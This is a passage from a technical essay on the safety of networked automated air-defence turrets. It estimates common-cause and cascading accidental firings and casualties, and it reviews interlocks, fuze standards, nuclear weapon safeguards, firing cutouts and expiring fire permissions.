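| All 200 turrets firing together | Practically never | Once in about 5,500 years |

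Both networks have the same average number of firings because the model moves some firings from separate days onto one day without adding any. The chance of at least one firing is slightly lower with shared faults, so by that measure the network with shared faults is slightly safer. Only the spread of the yearly count shows the danger, and nobody can measure the spread until a mass firing happens. In ten years, either network would probably have about seven accidental firings, all of single turrets. With β at 5 percent, the chance of a mass firing in those ten years is about 0.2 percent.

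### What share of failures is common

The international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, has a checklist of about 40 questions on topics such as physical separation, staff training and variety of design. According to Hauge and colleagues, the answers lead to a β of 0.5 to 5 percent for decision-making logic, and 1 to 10 percent for sensors and the devices that carry out the decisions. An older method allowed values up to 30 percent.

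Field data suggest the standard's range is too low. Hauge and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance reports from six installations and sorted the failures into independent and common-cause ones. They recommended values from 11 percent for pressure safety valves to 20 percent for fire dampers, with 15 percent for gas detectors, fire detectors and process sensors. An industry handbook from 2013 had given 5 to 7 percent for the same equipment. The results varied a good deal, and some installations had no common-cause failures for certain types of component.

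Identical software should have a higher β than hardware, as the IFF fault shared by American warships suggests. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) estimated both for a nuclear reactor's shutdown system. For eight identical processors in four separate divisions, they put β at 4.5 percent for hardware and 43 percent for software. They estimated that a further 57 percent of software failures would affect both processors in one division, and only 0.3 percent would be confined to a single processor. These figures are scores from a weighted checklist, because too few software failures have been recorded to measure the rates.

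| β | Where the value comes from | Average time between 200-turret firings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | IEC 61508, lowest value for logic | 55,000 years |
| 5% | IEC 61508, highest value for logic | 5,500 years |
| 10% | IEC 61508, highest value for sensors and final devices | 2,700 years |
| 20% | Hauge and colleagues, fire dampers | 1,400 years |
| 43% | Shorthill and colleagues, identical software | 640 years |

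All these values describe equipment that fails to act when it should, such as a valve that does not close. They may not apply to accidental firing, which is the opposite kind of failure. They also come from groups much smaller than 200 units. The software figure is high because identical units share every defect, and this is also true of identical turrets. But turrets in different parts of a city detect different birds and aircraft, so the situation that triggers a defect may affect only a few of them. If every turret takes its tracks from one radar, the same trigger can affect them all. Shorthill and colleagues therefore give similarity of inputs as much weight as similarity of software.

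Accidental firings caused by mechanical faults and those caused by classifier errors need different values of β. A worn trigger part usually affects only one turret, but a shared classifier that mistakes a new type of friendly drone for a Shahed will make the same mistake at every turret the drone flies near.

The model's weakest assumption is that a shared cause affects either one unit or all of them. Hauge and colleagues note that real events often affect two or three units out of four. The pins that sheared at Lohatla, for example, had broken in ten of the army's 48 guns. Shorthill and colleagues use a modified version in which a unit can belong to several groups, each with its own β. Suppose the 200 turrets stand at 20 sites, and the ten at each site share a power supply and a local radar feed. If 10 percent of each turret's failures affect its whole site and another 5 percent affect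 the whole network, all ten turrets at one of the sites will fire together about once in 137 years. An accident of that size is 40 times as likely as one involving all 200.

Weather can also cause several turrets to fire by accident on the same day, even if they have no fault in common. If each turret's average daily risk stays at 1 in 100,000 but all of it falls on the foggiest 1 percent of days, its risk on those days is 1 in 1,000. The expected number of firings is still 0.73 a year, but two or more turrets will fire by accident on the same day about once in 16 years instead of once in 1,400. This is true even though the turrets' errors on any given day are independent.

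### When one firing causes another

To estimate the size of a cascade, let *R* be the average number of further firings that each firing causes directly. One initial firing leads to *R* firings in the next round, each of those leads to *R* more, which makes *R*² in the round after that, and so on. The expected total is

*S* = 1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + …

Multiplying both sides by *R* gives the same series without its first term, so *RS* = *S* − 1, and therefore

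*S* = 1 / (1 − *R*)

as long as *R* is below 1. If *R* is 0.5, an initial firing leads to two firings in total, counting itself. If *R* is 0.9, it leads to ten. Near 1, small changes matter a great deal: reducing *R* from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total to five. The network's 0.73 initial firings a year become 1.46 at an *R* of 0.5, while the chance of having any accident in a year stays at 52 percent.

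The same mathematics describes infections, in which each case causes *R* further cases on average. In *Scaling Behavior of Threshold Epidemics*, Ben-Naim and Krapivsky (2012) derive the formula for the average size of an outbreak in a simple epidemic model, and work out how outbreak sizes vary. In their model, the first case infects nobody with probability 1 / (1 + *R*). At an *R* of 0.9, 53 percent of outbreaks therefore end with the first case, although the average outbreak has ten cases. An armed force whose network has this *R* could see several accidents in a row involving one turret each and wrongly conclude that its turrets do not set each other off.

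At *R* = 1 the formula no longer works, because each firing causes one more on average and the terms of the series never shrink. Most cascades still end quickly. But the probability of a cascade falls so slowly with its size that, in an unlimited network, about one in 18 would reach 100 turrets or more, and the average size would be infinite.

A cascade in a real network can run out of turrets to trigger. In the epidemic model, nobody catches the disease twice, so once *n* of the *N* members have had it, *R* falls to (1 − *n*/*N*) times its starting value. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky find that at *R* = 1 the average outbreak grows in proportion to *N*^(1/3) and the largest outbreaks in proportion to *N*^(2/3). For 200 turrets, these expressions give about 6 and 34, which are only rough sizes because they leave out constant factors. In a network eight times as large, the average cascade would be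 twice as large and the largest four times as large.

The limited number of weapons matters even when *R* is somewhat below 1. In a network of 200, it has an effect when *R* is within roughly 0.17 of 1, so the average at *R* = 0.9 would be somewhat less than the ten that the simple formula gives.

When *R* is above 1, a cascade either dies out early or spreads to a large part of the network. According to *Solution of an infection model near threshold*, the chance that it spreads this far is 1 − 1/*R*, and the fraction *r* of the network that it then reaches satisfies *r* + e^(−*Rr*) = 1.

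| *R* | Effect of one initial firing in a network of 200 turrets |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 firings on average |
| 0.5 | 2 firings on average |
| 0.9 | Somewhat under 10 on average |
| 1 | Several on average, occasionally dozens |
| 1.5 | A one in three chance of a cascade through about 117 turrets |
| 2 | An even chance of a cascade through about 159 turrets |

These results assume that every turret can set off every other. Turrets that react only to their neighbours would behave differently, and Ben-Naim and Krapivsky describe the effect of such layouts as an open problem. The model also assumes that each turret takes part only once, like a patient who recovers and cannot be infected again. A gun with ammunition left can fire again, so weapons in an exchange between two armies would not drop out in this way.

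Nobody has measured *R* for linked weapons, but engineers have measured it for power grids, where the failure of one transmission line can overload others. In *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, Ren and Dobson (2008) studied nine years of records from a grid with about 200 lines. They treated outages more than an hour apart as separate cascades, and outages more than a minute apart within a cascade as successive stages. Of 396 outages, 296 were initial and 100 followed from others, so *R* was about 100/396, or 0.25. A model using a single value of *R* matched the range of cascade sizes in the data well.

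The match doesn't cover a large group of about 260 outages over two days, which Ren and Dobson had to leave out because they had no recorded times. Their method also infers a cascade from timing alone. If lightning brought down two lines ten minutes apart, they would count the second outage as a consequence of the first, although it was a common-cause failure. Investigators of a weapons accident would face the same ambiguity if two turrets fired a few seconds apart.

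*R* may also change during a cascade. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, examined 8,864 outages on a larger grid. Each initial outage led to 0.18 more on average, each of those to 0.38, and each in the following stage to 0.52, until the figure levelled off at about 0.75. The overall average was only 0.29 because most cascades ended early, so most of the outages counted came from the early stages. Each outage would lead to an average total of 1.4, counting itself, if *R* stayed at 0.29, but to four at the 0.75 reached late in a long cascade.

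When a power line fails, the remaining lines carry more power, which makes further outages more likely. Linked weapons might behave similarly if the first shots led crews to expect an attack and release more guns to fire, but the shots might also lead someone to switch the guns off. If the pattern holds for weapons, judging a network by its small incidents will underestimate how prone it is to cascades. Dobson and Carreras calculated that reducing the spread early does more to prevent large cascades than the same reduction later.

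### From firings to casualties

The number of people hit depends on how many weapons fire, how long they fire and who is in the way. For a rough estimate, multiply five factors:

expected people hit = *W* × *f* × *t* × *n* × *h*

*W* is the number of weapons firing, *f* is the number of rounds each fires per second, *t* is the time to stop in seconds, *n* is the number of people in each weapon's arc of fire, and *h* is the chance that one round hits a particular person in that arc. When many rounds are fired, the product of these five quantities slightly overstates the number of people hit, because it counts someone hit twice as two people.

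The M2 heavy machine gun fires 550 rounds a minute, or about nine a second. Phalanx fires 3,000 or 4,500 a minute, according to *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024), a brochure from the gun's maker, General Dynamics. The higher setting is 75 rounds a second, about eight times the rate of the M2.

The values of the other factors have to be invented. Suppose that a gun fires level with the ground and spreads its bullets evenly over a band 500 metres wide and 10 metres high, an area of 5,000 square metres. A standing person takes up about half a square metre of that area, so *h* is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that 100 people are in the band.

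| Time to stop | M2: rounds fired | M2: expected people hit | Phalanx: rounds fired | Phalanx: expected people hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 9 | 0.09 | 75 | 0.7 |
| 3 seconds | 28 | 0.3 | 225 | 2.2 |
| 10 seconds | 92 | 0.9 | 750 | 7 |
| 21 seconds | 193 | 1.9 | 1,550 | 14 |

The last row shows the longest time a Phalanx can fire without reloading. Its 1,550 rounds last 21 seconds at the full rate, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*.

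If one machine gun fires accidentally for three seconds, most likely nobody is hit. If a shared fault fires all 200 turrets for three seconds, each with 100 people in its arc, the expected number of people hit is 55. With 200 guns that fire as fast as Phalanx, it would be about 445.

The average number of casualties also makes the risk of a mass firing hard to see. With β at 5 percent, the machine-gun network would hit about 0.2 people a year on average. Only 5 percent of that would come from the mass firing, and the rest would come from separate accidents that each hit one person at most.

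The real figures could be far higher or lower. At Lohatla, a burst of at most about 20 rounds killed or injured 24 people, more than one per round, compared with one person hit per 100 rounds in the example. The gun there fired along a line of crews, about the worst arrangement possible, and its 35 mm shells can injure several people at once if they explode. A turret firing up at a drone is much less dangerous. If its bullets come down at random over an area with 200 people outdoors per square kilometre, and each person again presents a target of half a square metre, about one round in 10,000 will hit someone.

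The time it takes to stop the weapons can also grow with their number. Suppose one operator has to switch off ten machine guns individually, and each takes two seconds. The first gun fires for two seconds, the second for four and the tenth for 20, which adds up to 110 seconds of firing and about 1,000 rounds, if the ammunition belts are long enough. That is 55 times the 18 rounds a single gun would have fired. In general, *m* guns that take *s* seconds each to stop will fire for a total of *s* × *m*(*m* + 1)/2 seconds, so the total grows roughly with the square of their number. If one switch stopped all the guns, the total would grow only in proportion to their number.

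### Which factor a designer can reduce most

Each factor multiplies the others, so halving any one of them halves the expected casualties. Some are much easier to reduce than others.

| Factor | Example of a change | Reduction in expected casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons firing | A shared fault reaches one turret instead of 200 | 200-fold, but only for shared faults |
| People in the arc and chance of a hit | The barrel cannot point level at a crowd, only above it | About 100-fold |
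| Time to stop | Phalanx fires 60 rounds instead of its whole magazine | 26-fold |
| Rounds per second | Phalanx fires at 3,000 rounds a minute instead of 4,500 | 1.5-fold |

The rate of fire leaves the least room for reduction because the gun needs it to hit a fast target. Limiting the length of each burst interferes less with the gun's ability to do so. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* says the earliest production model could fire either continuously or in bursts of 60 or 100 rounds, and a later one matched the burst length to the type of target. A 60-round burst at 4,500 rounds a minute lasts 0.8 seconds, less time than most operators would need to react. How much the limit helps depends on how soon an operator would otherwise stop the gun. If that took three seconds, the limit would cut the number of rounds only about fourfold. It also does nothing if the gun keeps tracking a false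 target and fires burst after burst.

Limiting the direction of fire reduces the risk from a single gun the most. The hundredfold figure comes from the invented densities, which give one casualty per 100 rounds for level fire and one per 10,000 for falling bullets. The reduction would be larger if a designer could keep the barrel from pointing towards people at all. Phalanx can turn about 150 degrees to either side, and current models turn at about 115 degrees a second, so without a physical stop a misdirected gun could swing from open sea to a neighbouring ship in about a second. A turret in a city has people on every side and has to aim low to hit low-flying drones, so its designer can rule out fewer directions and has to rely more on short bursts.

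In a large network, the number of weapons firing matters most, because no other factor in the table can multiply the size of an accident by 200. If a shared fault fired 200 fast guns, each limited to 60 rounds, they would still fire 12,000 rounds, or nearly eight full Phalanx magazines' worth.

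## Interlocks and physical limits on each weapon

A weapon must fire whenever its commander orders it to and never at any other time. Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on the safety of American nuclear weapons, calls this the "Always/Never" problem in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. The two aims conflict because any switch that prevents an accidental firing can also fail to close when the crew needs to fire. For this reason, the US Army objected to an extra safety switch on missile warheads in the late 1950s.

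A simple calculation shows the size of the conflict. Suppose a switch closes by mistake once in 1,000 opportunities, and fails to close once in every 1,000 times it is ordered to. Engineers can put two of these switches in series, so that current must pass through both, or side by side, so that either one is enough.

| Arrangement | Fires without an order | Fails to fire when ordered |
|---|---|---|
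| One switch | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two in series | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Two side by side | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two series pairs, side by side | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 250,000 |

The Army was right that a second switch in series makes the weapon less reliable. But it only doubles the failures to fire, while cutting accidental firings a thousandfold. Four switches make both kinds of failure rarer than one switch does. The figures are invented and hold only if the switches fail independently.

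Every pin someone has to pull and every switch someone has to turn delays the first shot, and adding more parts cannot recover that time. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American nuclear bombers, wrote in 1959 of a "point of balance" between safety and "weapon reliability and quick reaction time", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

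### Layers that keep a gun from firing

The *Weapons and Ammunition Safety Handbook* (2020), published by the Swedish defence procurement agency FMV, requires an electrically fired gun to have a manually operated safety switch that breaks the firing circuit and is separate from the trigger. Firing therefore takes two actions, one to arm the gun and one to shoot. The handbook also recommends a mechanical block that holds the striker directly and is not part of the trigger linkage, so a broken linkage cannot release the striker.

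Another recommendation is to keep the electrical connector from touching the cartridge's primer until the crew intends to fire. The gap stops a surge from reaching the primer, as an unplugged rocket cable would have done on the Forrestal.

A gun can also be built so that a loss of power or signal makes it safe. Reed, an engineer at a US Navy weapons centre, describes such a system for a helicopter's 20 mm gun in *M197 Weapon Command/Control System*. A continuous electrical loop connects the cockpit control panel to the gun's control unit. Any component that detects a fault can open the loop. The panel then cannot arm the gun, and it turns on a warning light. A loss of power in the control unit also counts as a fault.

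The panel tracks the state of the gun on two separate logic chips. If they show different states, the crew has to switch the whole system off and on again. Reed's design goals ruled out microcontrollers and embedded software. An automated turret needs software to recognise and track its targets, but the circuit that allows current to reach the trigger could still be built without microcontrollers or software.

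### What fuze standards require

Missiles, explosive shells and attack drones have a further safeguard, the fuze, which sets off the warhead at the right moment. The fuze must also keep the warhead from exploding in storage, in the launcher or close to the people who fired it, but it does not prevent an accidental launch.

Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, according to *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024) by Redington, a US Army fuze engineer. Redington writes that most of the later requirements were introduced after soldiers and civilians had been killed. The American standard now sets maximum failure rates for each phase. The figures below come from an older edition, *MIL-STD-1316E*, and match those Redington gives for launched munitions. The current edition is *Revision F* (2017).

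| Phase | Fuze arms too early | Warhead functions too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before the arming sequence starts | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before the munition leaves the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before it reaches a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

The NATO equivalent, STANAG 4187, sets similar limits. Siebold, Larisch and Häring (2010), in *Safety Assessment of Fuzing Systems Using IEC 61508*, convert the one-in-a-million limit into an hourly rate. If a fuze spends ten years (roughly 100,000 hours) in service before launch, its safety system may fail at most once in 100 billion hours. That is one hundredth of the lowest failure rate in the range that the general standard, IEC 61508, sets for its highest safety level. They conclude that a fuze needs at least two independent electronic safety systems, because a single system could not credibly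 reach this rate.

Both standards require at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent arming on its own and each responding to a different physical condition of launch. A shell's fuze might need both the violent acceleration in the barrel and the spin from the rifling to arm. Speed and acceleration would not count as two conditions, because any event that produces one also produces the other.

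The fuze has to sense these conditions itself. The *Fuze Safety Design Quiz*, a teaching aid for designers, describes an invalid design in which a missile's guidance computer reports that the missile has accelerated at 10 g for eight seconds after the launch signal. One objection it lists is that the fuze has not sensed the acceleration directly. A faulty computer could report a launch that never happened. A launch signal is not enough either, because it shows only that someone or something sent a command.

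Janow (2012), who chaired the US Army's fuze safety board, explains in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* the additions then planned for the current edition. Some fuzes have no mechanical barrier between the detonator and the main charge, so only a lack of electrical energy keeps them safe. The additions would require these fuzes to have at least three breaks in the energy supply, controlled by at least two separate logic devices. At least one break would have to work "in a dynamic mode", which usually means that it passes energy only while a circuit keeps switching it on and off. If it sticks in either position, no energy gets through.

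Redington treats software even more strictly. Engineers estimate a fuze's failure rate with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that could lead to an accident. If an accident requires two faults, they multiply the probabilities of those faults. Under the Army board's guidance, they assign software and microprocessor logic a failure probability of around 100 percent, so the rest of the design must meet the limit alone. If a mechanical lock fails once in a million times, the combined probability is 1 × 0.000001, or one in a million. If engineers instead assumed that the software and the lock each failed once in a thousand times, the calculated total would be the same, but half of the protection would depend on a software failure rate that is very hard to measure.

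The fuze limits do not apply to gun turrets, but they are a useful comparison. The hypothetical turret in the casualty estimate, with a daily risk of 1 in 100,000, has about a 3.6 percent chance of firing by accident in ten years. A limit of one in a million over the same period would be about 36,000 times lower. If 200 turrets met that limit and their faults were independent, the chance of any accidental firing among them in a decade would be 1 in 5,000.

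The accuracy of a calculated rate depends on the list of faults behind it. Redington thinks results that depend on probabilities below one in a trillion miss the point of the analysis, and he warns that most surprises involve people. In one of his examples, certified components failed because someone had marked them "pass".

A fuze must also become safe again if the munition fails to explode. Northrop Grumman's *Electronic Fuzes Advance Modern Weapon Systems*, a manufacturer's paper, claims that an electronic fuze without power is as safe as on the day it left the factory, whereas a mechanical fuze stays armed forever. But an electronic fuze may not be safe as soon as it loses power, because its firing energy takes time to drain. Janow's revision replaced the older standard's 30-minute requirement with a time "as short as practical". Anyone who approaches a fallen drone, as the two soldiers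 at Beit Hanoun did, needs to know which type of fuze it has and how long to wait.

### The Goldsboro accident

Nuclear weapons have the strictest safety requirements of any weapon, partly because of a bomber crash that tested their earlier protections. The first American atomic bombs were fairly safe in a crash because crews kept the nuclear core separate until shortly before use. In the late 1950s designers began to seal the core inside, which made the bombs quicker to use but meant that safety depended on switches and sensors to prevent an explosion.

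On 24 January 1961, a B-52 carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons, broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. In *The final switch*, Wellerstein (2013), a historian of nuclear weapons, quotes a 1987 Sandia review that traces what happened to one of the bombs.

A safety pin, which the crew could pull from the cockpit with a lanyard, kept the bomb's generator from supplying power. As the bomb bay twisted, the lanyard pulled the pin out. The falling bomb then tugged its cable free of the aircraft, which started the generator. Pressure switches detected the loss of height, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. A switch that the crew controlled from the cockpit was still set to "safe" and stopped the signal.

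According to Weaver, the bomb had four safety mechanisms, and the aircraft's break-up and the bomb's fall damaged or activated three of them. Most of the mechanisms tested for the same thing, and a bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft loses height and opens its parachute just like one dropped on purpose. If each mechanism alone would fail in one accident in 100, and the failures were independent, all four would fail in one accident in 100 million. When one event defeats three of them, only the fourth is left, and the chance that all four fail rises to one in 100.

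The last switch was not very dependable. A Sandia film that Wellerstein quotes mentions "some 30-some incidents" in which this type of switch had operated inadvertently. A 28-volt signal turned the switch, so a short circuit could turn it too. Weaver adds that crew members could bump the control or play with it when bored.

The impact turned the second bomb's switch to "armed", according to the National Security Archive. That bomb was further from exploding, because its parachute had not opened and its timer had not started the high-voltage battery. The shock had also broken the switch's contacts. According to the 1987 review, this bomb's conventional explosive detonated on impact, but Weaver writes that no explosion occurred. Weaver's version better explains how investigators could examine the switch afterwards.

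The lanyards were meant to make arming easier, but they also allowed the aircraft to arm the bomb without any action by the crew. Power had proposed removing them in 1959 because he wanted an arrangement that worked better in operations. In this case the same change would improve both readiness and safety, and a programme to make it was under way when the B-52 crashed.

### Strong links and weak links

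In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, set safety limits for nuclear bombs that are still in force. Before a bomb receives its arming signal, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion must be no more than one in a billion over the bomb's lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in any accident, such as a crash or fire. An earlier Pentagon study had proposed accepting one accidental hydrogen bomb explosion every 100,000 years and one accidental atomic bomb explosion every 125 years, on the assumption that the public would tolerate them as often as major natural disasters.

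Sandia's engineers could not show that existing bombs met Walske's limits, because too few accidents had happened to calculate a rate. Instead, they began to burn and crush components. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched. The engineers showed the remains to visiting officials in a "burned board room". They based their new design, which Weaver and the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* both describe, on the assumption that no one can predict what an accident will do to the wiring.

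A metal barrier encloses the parts that can set off the bomb and keeps out stray electricity. The only way through is a strong link, a tough mechanical switch that opens the path only when it receives a particular pattern of long and short pulses. Lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to reproduce this pattern, and a wrong pattern locks the switch in its safe position. Modern weapons have two strong links with different patterns. A person has to enter one pattern, which the weapon does not store, while a sensor supplies the other only if the weapon follows the expected flight path.

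No barrier can survive every fire, so the weapon also contains a weak link, a part that the bomb needs in order to explode and that fails at a lower temperature than the strong links and the barrier. A fire therefore disables the bomb before the protections against accidental detonation fail. Two protections that each fail once in a thousand accidents give the required one in a million, but Weaver stresses that this multiplication is valid only if they fail independently, which is harder to achieve as a system grows more complex.

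A coded firing signal would work for guns and rockets too, since a circuit that fires only on a complex pattern would not have responded to the surge on the Forrestal. Cost has been the main obstacle, even for nuclear weapons. By 1990, more than two decades after engineers first recommended the new design, only half of the American stockpile had it.

Walske's limits apply only before the arming signal. A nuclear bomb is unarmed for almost its whole life, but a turret on duty may be armed every night. Once the crew releases the turret's safety switch, a strong link is already open and offers no protection against a wrong target or a gun that turns the wrong way.

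### Limits on where a gun points and fires

An end-stop limits how far the mount can turn, whereas a firing cutout leaves the gun free to move but breaks the firing circuit while the barrel points into a prohibited sector. A gun needs both because an end-stop does not stop a gun that is already firing, and a cutout does not stop one whose trigger has jammed mechanically.

Warships have long used cutouts to keep their guns from hitting the ship itself. *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, an old US Navy manual, describes a metal disc, or cam, with a raised area for every direction in which the gun would hit the ship. As the gun moves, a pin rides over the cam and breaks the firing circuit when it climbs onto a raised area. Each gun needs its own cam, which the crew plots by looking through the barrel and tracing the edge of the ship's structure.

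Ships still fired into their own superstructures, causing "numerous casualties". According to the manual, this happened because crews had cut or aligned the cams wrongly or had not maintained the mechanism. On most guns of six-inch calibre and above, the cutout broke the electrical firing circuit but not the percussion one, which had only a warning light.

Cutouts need a margin because a gun does not stop instantly. The manual requires a margin of eight degrees for 40 mm guns, which keep firing briefly after the circuit opens. *MIL-G-45981(WC)*, an American specification for a gun on a wheeled or ground mount, calls for a turning speed of at least 75 degrees a second. A gun at that speed crosses eight degrees in about a tenth of a second and would turn 150 degrees in the two seconds an operator might need to react.

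The same specification includes an electrical switch that stops the gun's powered rise or fall one to three degrees before the barrel reaches the mechanical stop. At 60 degrees a second, the gun would cross that gap in a twentieth of a second at most, so the mechanical stop still has to be strong enough to catch a moving gun. *Weapon Integrations on High Speed Craft* (Lea and Green, 2025) recommends the same pairing for guns on small boats, with a "soft stop" that slows or halts the gun before the hard one.

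Software can move a prohibited sector to follow another ship, while fixed cams protect only the ship that carries them. When El Paso's Phalanx gun hit the Iwo Jima in 1989, only a system that tracked the Iwo Jima's position could have withheld fire in that direction. But a software sector depends on correct position and heading data, and it cannot stop a fault between the computer and the trigger.

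| Limit | How quickly it acts | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical end-stop | On contact | A missing or broken stop |
| Firing cutout | About a tenth of a second | A badly cut cam; another path to the trigger |
| Software no-fire sector | A fraction of a second | Wrong position data; a fault after the computer |
| Stop button | Two seconds or more | An inattentive operator; a lost connection to the gun |

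At Lohatla an end-stop might have halted the gun in time, but the burst was too short for a stop button to help.

An emergency stop button is still useful in longer accidents. FMV requires one wherever the ordinary controls could not prevent injury. It recommends that the stop disconnect the energy source and be as close to that source as possible, to reduce the wiring through which a fault could bypass it. If several people can fire a weapon, each must be able to make it safe independently. For a remotely controlled turret, a stop button in the control room works only while the connection does. Designers can avoid this weakness by making the gun fire only while it receives a permission signal, so that it stops if the connection fails.

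### Limits on the length of fire and the people nearby

Burst limits like those on Phalanx shorten an accidental burst, but most published rules on burst length are meant to keep the barrel from overheating. FMV requires manufacturers to find out how many rounds a gun can fire before it gets hot enough to set off a cartridge waiting in the barrel, an accident known as cook-off. Neither a safety switch nor a firing cutout prevents cook-off, because it needs no signal from the trigger, but a burst limit makes it less likely by keeping the barrel cooler.

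To keep a gun from firing burst after burst, designers can require the operator to authorize each one. If each decision takes two seconds, it uses a third of the time a jet-powered drone is within a turret's range.

Loading less ammunition limits how many rounds a weapon can fire, regardless of any software fault. An M2 machine gun with a 100-round belt runs out after about 11 seconds of continuous fire. In a large raid, though, the gun may run out while drones are still approaching.

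On a firing range, the army can also keep people away. FMV requires a calculated danger area for every combination of weapon and ammunition, and the range staff close it off. Closing off the danger area isn't practical in a city. Heavy machine-gun bullets can travel more than six kilometres, so the danger area around a turret that fires in all directions covers over 110 square kilometres. Kyiv's residents can stay behind interior walls during a raid, but they would get no warning of an accidental burst.

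The fuze in an explosive munition can also stay unarmed until the warhead is well clear of its launcher. FMV points out that this conflicts with the need to hit targets at short range. A missile that has not yet armed can strike a drone close to the launcher without exploding.

### What the limits cost

An attacker can exploit any direction in which a weapon is prevented from firing. Lea and Green describe this problem on a boat, where a gun that cannot point low enough cannot hit targets close to the hull. In rough seas, even a slight roll can lift the barrel above its target.

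A turret on a city roof has the same problem with low-flying drones. Suppose that it stands 20 metres above the ground and a stop keeps its barrel at least five degrees above the horizontal, so that it cannot fire at people in the street. At a distance *d*, the lowest point it can hit is

20 + *d* × tan 5° = 20 + 0.087*d* metres

At one kilometre, the stop prevents the gun from hitting anything lower than 107 metres above the ground. A drone flying at 50 metres enters the gun's field of fire only at about 340 metres. A jet-powered drone crosses that distance in two seconds, compared with six for the full kilometre, so the stop cuts the time available to shoot by two-thirds. More turrets could cover the gap from other directions, but each one adds to the city's risk of an accident.

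The old Navy manual resolved this conflict in favour of firing. It told crews not to cut cams that would protect rigging and antennas, because these would have reduced the field of fire. Crews had to plan peacetime target practice around such obstructions, but in wartime "these hazards must be accepted."

Crews also remove protections that slow them down, as they did with the pins and cables on the Forrestal. Maintenance is a legitimate reason to remove a protection. FMV allows technicians to aim a gun in prohibited directions while they work on it, but someone has to restore the limits before the gun fires again. On Reed's helicopter gun, the crew can clear several types of fault by pressing the warning light. This keeps a brief electrical fault from disabling the gun in combat, but a crew that sees many false warnings may start pressing the light without looking for the cause.

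A 1959 Sandia study considered a "war-peace" switch for nuclear bombers, placed behind glass like a fire alarm. Breaking the glass takes a second and leaves evidence, so a crew could act quickly in war but could not easily leave the switch on "war" unnoticed. End-stops and cutouts add no delay during an engagement, so crews have less reason to bypass them than a pin that someone has to pull, unless drones are coming from the blocked sector.

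## Safeguards in the network and its software

An end-stop or a burst limit protects the people around one gun, but it can't keep a false track from reaching the other guns in a network. To prevent that, designers have to control what data each weapon accepts from the network and how long the weapon may act on that data. Most of these measures also make the defence slower or easier to disable.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | Main cost |
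|---|---|---|
| Permission that expires | Continued firing after contact is lost or permission withdrawn | Jamming disarms the weapons |
| Authenticated orders | Corrupted, misaddressed or forged orders | A weapon with the wrong key ignores genuine orders |
| Confirmation by the weapon's own sensor | False tracks from elsewhere | No firing at targets the weapon can't detect itself |
| Voting among sensors | False tracks and wrong labels | Extra equipment, and little benefit if the sensors share errors |
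| Separate groups, staged updates and varied designs | Shared software errors and cascades | Slower improvements and less shared warning |
| Automatic pause | Weapons that react to each other | A gap in the defence if the attack is real |

### Permission that expires

An ordinary order to open fire stands until someone cancels it, so a gun that loses contact with its control room may go on firing. With expiring permission, the control room sends a short message every second, and each message allows the gun to fire for only the next few seconds. If the messages stop, whether because an operator withheld them or because the control room lost power, a timer opens the firing circuit, which stops the gun.

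The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) says designers should consider a "time of validity" for every safety-significant command. It also says a system that loses communications for a set time should return to a safe state and alert its operator. Under the 2023 edition of the department's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break it off or request an operator's input. Paul Scharre noted in a 2023 commentary for the think tank CNAS that the limit on area was new, while the limit on time dated from the original directive. These limits may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

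The designer must choose how long each permission lasts. Suppose a message renews the permission every second, and the radio link loses one message in five at random. A permission of *T* seconds then lapses by accident only if *T* messages in a row are lost, which happens about 3,600 × 0.8 × 0.2^*T* times an hour.

| Length of permission | Accidental lapses | Most rounds an M2 can fire after the last message |
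|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 115 an hour | 18 |
| 5 seconds | About one an hour | 46 |
| 10 seconds | One in about 140 days | 92 |

Five seconds looks like a reasonable compromise on these invented figures. But a jammer can block every message for as long as the raid lasts, rather than a random few, and every gun that depends on the radio link then stops within seconds. If each permission lasts longer, the enemy only has to start jamming earlier. Fixed turrets in a city can receive their messages by cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect, though a bomb or a digger can cut it. A crew beside the gun could also take over when the link fails, but armies buy automated turrets partly to avoid posting crews.

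Some forces instead give units more authority to fire when they lose contact. The Patriot battery that detected 15 false missiles in April 2003 had gained authority to fire by itself because it had lost contact with its command post. Expiring permission would have removed that authority, but would have left the battery defenceless if the missiles had been real. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive, since replaced, barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets after losing communications, but allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend occupied bases against attacks that came very fast or in great numbers.

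The renewal message also has to depend on more than a working link, or the computer will renew permission to fire at a false track as readily as at a real one. For example, the computer could stop sending the message when it no longer receives the positions of friendly aircraft. A data-link outage like the one before the Gettysburg shootdown would then suspend automatic fire until the crew had another way to identify aircraft.

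### Checks on incoming orders and tracks

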